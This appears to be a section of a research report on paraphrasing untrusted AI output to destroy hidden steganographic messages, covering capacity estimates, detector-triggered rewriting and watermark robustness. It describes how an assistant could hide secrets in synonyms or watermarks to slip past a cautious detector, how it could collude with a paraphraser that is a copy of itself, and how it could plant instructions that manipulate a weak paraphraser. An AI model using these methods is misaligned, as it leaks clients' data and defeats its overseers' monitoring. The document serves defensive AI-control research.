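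After paraphrasing, almost every code carried less than two bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt give as under three bits per kilobyte of text. At about 4.5 characters per token, a 500-token reply is 2.25 kilobytes and could carry up to 6.8 bits. At that rate, sending the key would take 38 replies, and sending the medical fact would take only one.

These results apply only to the codes they built, and a better sender might get more information through. Llama 2's answers to one of their two question sets had an average entropy of 783 bits, but they tried to send at most 30 bits with their instruction-based codes. They also estimated capacity from how often the whole message arrived. They acknowledge that this gives too low a figure because it ignores partly correct messages, although two other estimates gave similar results.

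The acronyms show why the paraphraser needs an advantage over the receiver in recognising hidden messages. A paraphraser that can't tell whether an acronym is real has to keep it. Suppose the receiver and the paraphraser each recognise a hidden message with probability $q$, independently of each other. An $n$-bit message gets through when the receiver recognises it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly $nq(1-q)$. For a 30-bit message, this is 7.5 bits when $q = 0.5$ and still 2.7 bits when $q = 0.9$.

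### Paraphrasing a high-capacity code

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports a test against a much denser code. Its system, MEC-LLM, adds a few trained layers to a language model so that the model hides random 128-bit secrets in its own text, at about 1.8 bits per token. The training goal is based on the minimum entropy coupling described earlier. A classifier that read only the text scored 0.62 at recognising altered outputs, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that also had the model's scores for every candidate token recognised them perfectly.

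Without paraphrasing, the receiver got 12.8% of the bits wrong. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the texts, using 13 different prompts that ranged from minimal edits to complete restructuring, the error rate rose to 48.7%. The formula used earlier to turn error rates into capacity gives:

| | Wrong bits | Information per bit sent | Information per token | Information per 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
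| Before paraphrasing | 12.8% | 0.45 bits | 0.81 bits | 403 bits |
| After paraphrasing | 48.7% | 0.0005 bits | 0.0009 bits | 0.44 bits |

This assumes that errors are independent and that a 0 is as likely to flip as a 1. If so, paraphrasing cuts the capacity about 900-fold, and sending the key takes nearly 600 replies. The medical fact is still at risk, because a sender could repeat the same bit in all 900 positions of a 500-token reply and let the receiver take a majority vote. The receiver would be right 78% of the time after one reply and 99% after ten.

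The figure of 0.44 bits depends heavily on that assumption. If 2.6% of the messages survived perfectly and the rest became noise, the average error rate would also be 48.7%, but about 22 bits per reply would get through. If the test used fewer than about 44 messages, it couldn't distinguish 48.7% from pure chance, and there might be no leak at all. An operator would need the results for individual messages to tell which of these cases is closest to the truth.

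### Rewriting only suspicious replies

Rewriting every reply is expensive, so an operator might prefer to rewrite only those that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested both policies in *StegoGuard-LM*. They took 104 replies with no hidden message from two small open models and made three altered versions of each. One version hid a message in the choice of synonyms, one in the choice of tokens throughout the reply, and one in invisible characters. A small Gemma model did the rewriting, and a separate program deleted any invisible characters it found.

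They set the detector at two levels. The cautious setting aimed to flag only 1% of innocent replies, while the sensitive one balanced missed messages against false alarms. The table shows how many of the 104 messages of each kind the defence stopped, and how many innocent replies it altered:

| Policy | Synonyms | Token choices | Invisible characters | Innocent replies altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
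| Rewrite everything | 103 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Sensitive detector | 72 | 104 | 104 | 35 |
| Cautious detector | 1 | 51 | 104 | 1 |

The same paraphraser thus stopped either nearly all or almost none of the synonym messages, depending on whether the detector sent it the text. A sender that knew the operator used the cautious setting could hide its messages in synonyms. Each synonym message held only one to four bits, so sending the key would take at least 64 replies, but the medical fact would fit in one. This is a strong reason to rewrite every reply when the secret is small.

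Dimgba and Williams also simulated a sender that switched to the other kind of wording code whenever a message failed. Against the sensitive detector, it delivered 19 bits in the final round of 48 replies, compared with 10 for a sender that never switched. The difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Randomizing the paraphraser's choices gave no clear advantage either.

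A message counts as "stopped" here if the receiver did not recover all of it, so part of it might still have leaked. For the token-choice code, 49.6% of the bits the receiver recovered after rewriting were correct, which is about what guessing would give. For synonyms, one message in 104 survived, which is compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 5%.

### Codes that survive rewriting

A sender can prepare for damage by adding redundancy, either with an error-correcting code or by embedding the same message many times. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) describe both methods and a weakness in this approach. They randomly deleted or duplicated one sample in 500 of a classical music recording. Neither they nor their colleagues could hear the difference, but the later samples shifted enough to confuse a typical hidden copyright mark. A paraphraser that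 merges two sentences could similarly disrupt a code that depends on counting sentences.

Redundancy helps less if the sender and receiver have no secret key. Li and Craver (2011) showed in *A square-root law for active wardens* that the number of errors needed to break such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text or other cover. If the cover is a hundred times longer, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors, so a message spread over more text can be destroyed by changing a smaller share of it. An operator can't rely on this limit if the assistant shares a key with the receiver.

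Watermarks suggest that a robust code could survive rewriting. Companies use them to mark text as AI-generated, for example by making the model slightly favour a secret set of tokens. Dimgba and Williams cite evidence that these marks can remain detectable after people or machines paraphrase the text, provided there is enough of it. A watermark usually carries very little information, often just whether it is present. But the medical fact is only one bit, so the assistant could watermark its reply for yes and leave it unmarked for no.

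Models can also improve their codes through training. Dimgba and Williams cite 2025 experiments in which models trained to communicate secretly could still do so despite monitoring and paraphrasing.

### Can a rewriter remove any watermark?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without making the text worse. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking method. They make a small random change, such as replacing a few words, keep it if the text is still as good, and repeat this many times. The result is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the prompt, and only a small share of those have the watermark.

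The attack assumes that the attacker can judge the quality of an answer. It also assumes that small changes often preserve quality and can lead fairly quickly from the original to almost any other good answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three watermarks for Llama 2. On average, the evidence for each watermark fell below the usual detection threshold, and GPT-4 rated the new texts only slightly worse than the originals.

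Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, found that neither assumption held well in practice. Their attacks removed watermarks only 26% of the time, and 10% once people had checked that the quality was intact. The best automatic quality judge scored 77 out of 100 for agreement with human judgements. To test the second assumption, they took two different answers to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the edited text had come from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, although a few cases needed a stronger model.

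Both results suggest that the medical fact could survive rewriting. If a watermark means yes and survives 74% of the time, and the receiver never detects one where there is none, he reads the fact correctly in 87% of cases. The origin test is more worrying because it suggests that an assistant could write one of two prepared answers, depending on the fact, and a receiver who knew both could still tell which one it chose after hundreds of edits.

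The proof is also of limited use to an operator because the attack by Zhang and colleagues preserves a text's quality but not its meaning. Their attacker can replace an essay with a different one that would get the same grade, but a booking assistant's paraphraser must keep the appointment details the same. An operator with a trusted model that could write equally good replies from scratch wouldn't need the untrusted one.

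A thought experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests another way to restrict the sender. Suppose a prompt has $N$ good answers, and the operator also requires the answer to pass a random test that only about one in $N$ answers would satisfy. The sender then has almost no choice left. A test that one answer in 1,000 passes would remove about ten bits of freedom. Zhang and colleagues noted that the models of 2023 couldn't do the necessary calculations. The sender could still signal by failing the test.

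### What rewriting costs

In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing lowered the scores that GPT-4 gave to models' answers to general questions by 8%. On mathematics problems, paraphrased answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, probably because a weaker model can restate a solution that it couldn't have found. At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing added about 5% to the cost of an answer and 50% to the time it took.

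A high average similarity score can also hide a dangerous mistake. Dimgba and Williams found that rewritten innocent replies had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means identical, but they caution that a high score doesn't guarantee every fact is correct. If a paraphraser changes "fast for eight hours" to "fast for six hours", the software may score the two replies as nearly identical, even though they could have very different consequences for a patient. A conventional program could check that every number in the reply matches the draft, but then any message hidden in the sender's choice of numbers would also get through.

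A weaker model can't replace every choice that might hide a message. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number chosen for encryption. The paraphraser may suspect that the number hides something but be unable to generate another. It also may not know whether it can safely swap two steps in a computer program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices, such as a prime number that doesn't come from a standard library. Over time, this moves the output towards fixed forms.

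### The rewriter as a new sender

A paraphraser chooses the words of its rewrite, so it can hide its own messages in them. Shill and Nandi found that one paraphraser left a statistical signature on the texts it rewrote. The signature shows that the wording reflects the paraphraser's choices, though it isn't itself a message. Wardens have abused the power to alter messages before. Anderson and Petitcolas recount that in 1586 the English secret police forged a postscript to a letter from Mary Queen of Scots to get the names of her fellow conspirators.

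The operator can limit this risk by denying the paraphraser access to the key and the client records. The paraphraser then can't put more information about them into the reply than the draft already contains. It could still leak a diagnosis that the draft openly tells the client, by encoding it in packet sizes for someone else on the network to read. If the paraphraser runs with a fixed seed, recomputing its output would reveal whether a compromised server had changed the wording.

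Recomputation wouldn't reveal a paraphraser that recognises the assistant's code and deliberately preserves the message. This is an obvious risk when the paraphraser and the assistant are copies of the same model, since both may be able to use the same code. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend a paraphraser too weak to read or preserve the hidden message. They warn that if the strongest model that can be trusted is much weaker than the assistant, paraphrasing may reduce the quality of the outputs too much.

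The assistant could also put instructions in the draft to manipulate a weak paraphraser, such as a request to keep certain phrases unchanged. Roger and Greenblatt left these attacks out of their tests because, they argued, an operator could train the paraphraser to resist them. An operator who relies on paraphrasing has to test for such attacks, because a paraphraser that follows the draft's instructions lets the assistant control the wording.
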